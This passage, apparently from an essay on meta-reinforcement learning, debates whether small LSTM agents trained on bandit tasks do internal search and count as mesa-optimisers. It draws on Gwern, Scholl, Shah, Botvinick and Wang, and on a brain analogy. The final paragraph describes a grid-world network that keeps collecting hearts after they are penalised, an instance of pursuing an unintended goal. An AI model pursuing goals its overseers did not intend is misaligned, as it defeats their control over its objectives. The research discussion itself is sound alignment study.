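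Behaviour rules out some internal structures. A 100-trial bandit with two arms and two outcomes has more than $10^{59}$ possible histories before its last trial. A 48-unit LSTM has roughly 10,000 weights, so it can't store a separate response for each history and has to compress them. But it could make the same choices by applying a fixed formula to a few counts or by comparing possible futures internally. The comparison with exact Bayesian solutions supports the first half of Gwern's account, that the activations carry the relevant statistics, but doesn't show how the network uses them to choose. To demonstrate search, researchers would have to find where a network represents its options and their scores, change one of those scores and check that the choice changes accordingly.

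The definition of search is also a problem. UCB scores every arm and picks the highest, so it counts as search under a loose enough definition. Scholl joked that he had become a "search panpsychist" who sees search everywhere. Shah replied that on this view any generally intelligent policy from reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and no experiment could make that more or less likely.

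Scholl's remaining argument was about the brain. If the 2018 proposal is right and the prefrontal cortex does search, then the only known highly capable general learner has a searching algorithm inside a slower one, and future AI systems might develop the same arrangement. This argument doesn't depend on what the small LSTMs do. The later mouse experiments give some support to the 2018 proposal, in one prefrontal region, but did not test whether the prefrontal cortex searches.

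Botvinick and Wang have since described the effect less dramatically. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which they wrote with four colleagues, states that meta-learning "can be used to construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms" and credits this to recent machine learning research. They keep the term "learning algorithm", which Shah had accepted, and present the result as something researchers can produce on purpose.

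A network can also pursue an unintended goal without any internal search. In the grid world of Kirsch and colleagues, the ordinary network kept collecting hearts after the experimenters had attached a penalty to them. A stored habit of approaching hearts is enough to explain this, so a trained system without a mesa-optimiser could still pursue an unintended goal.
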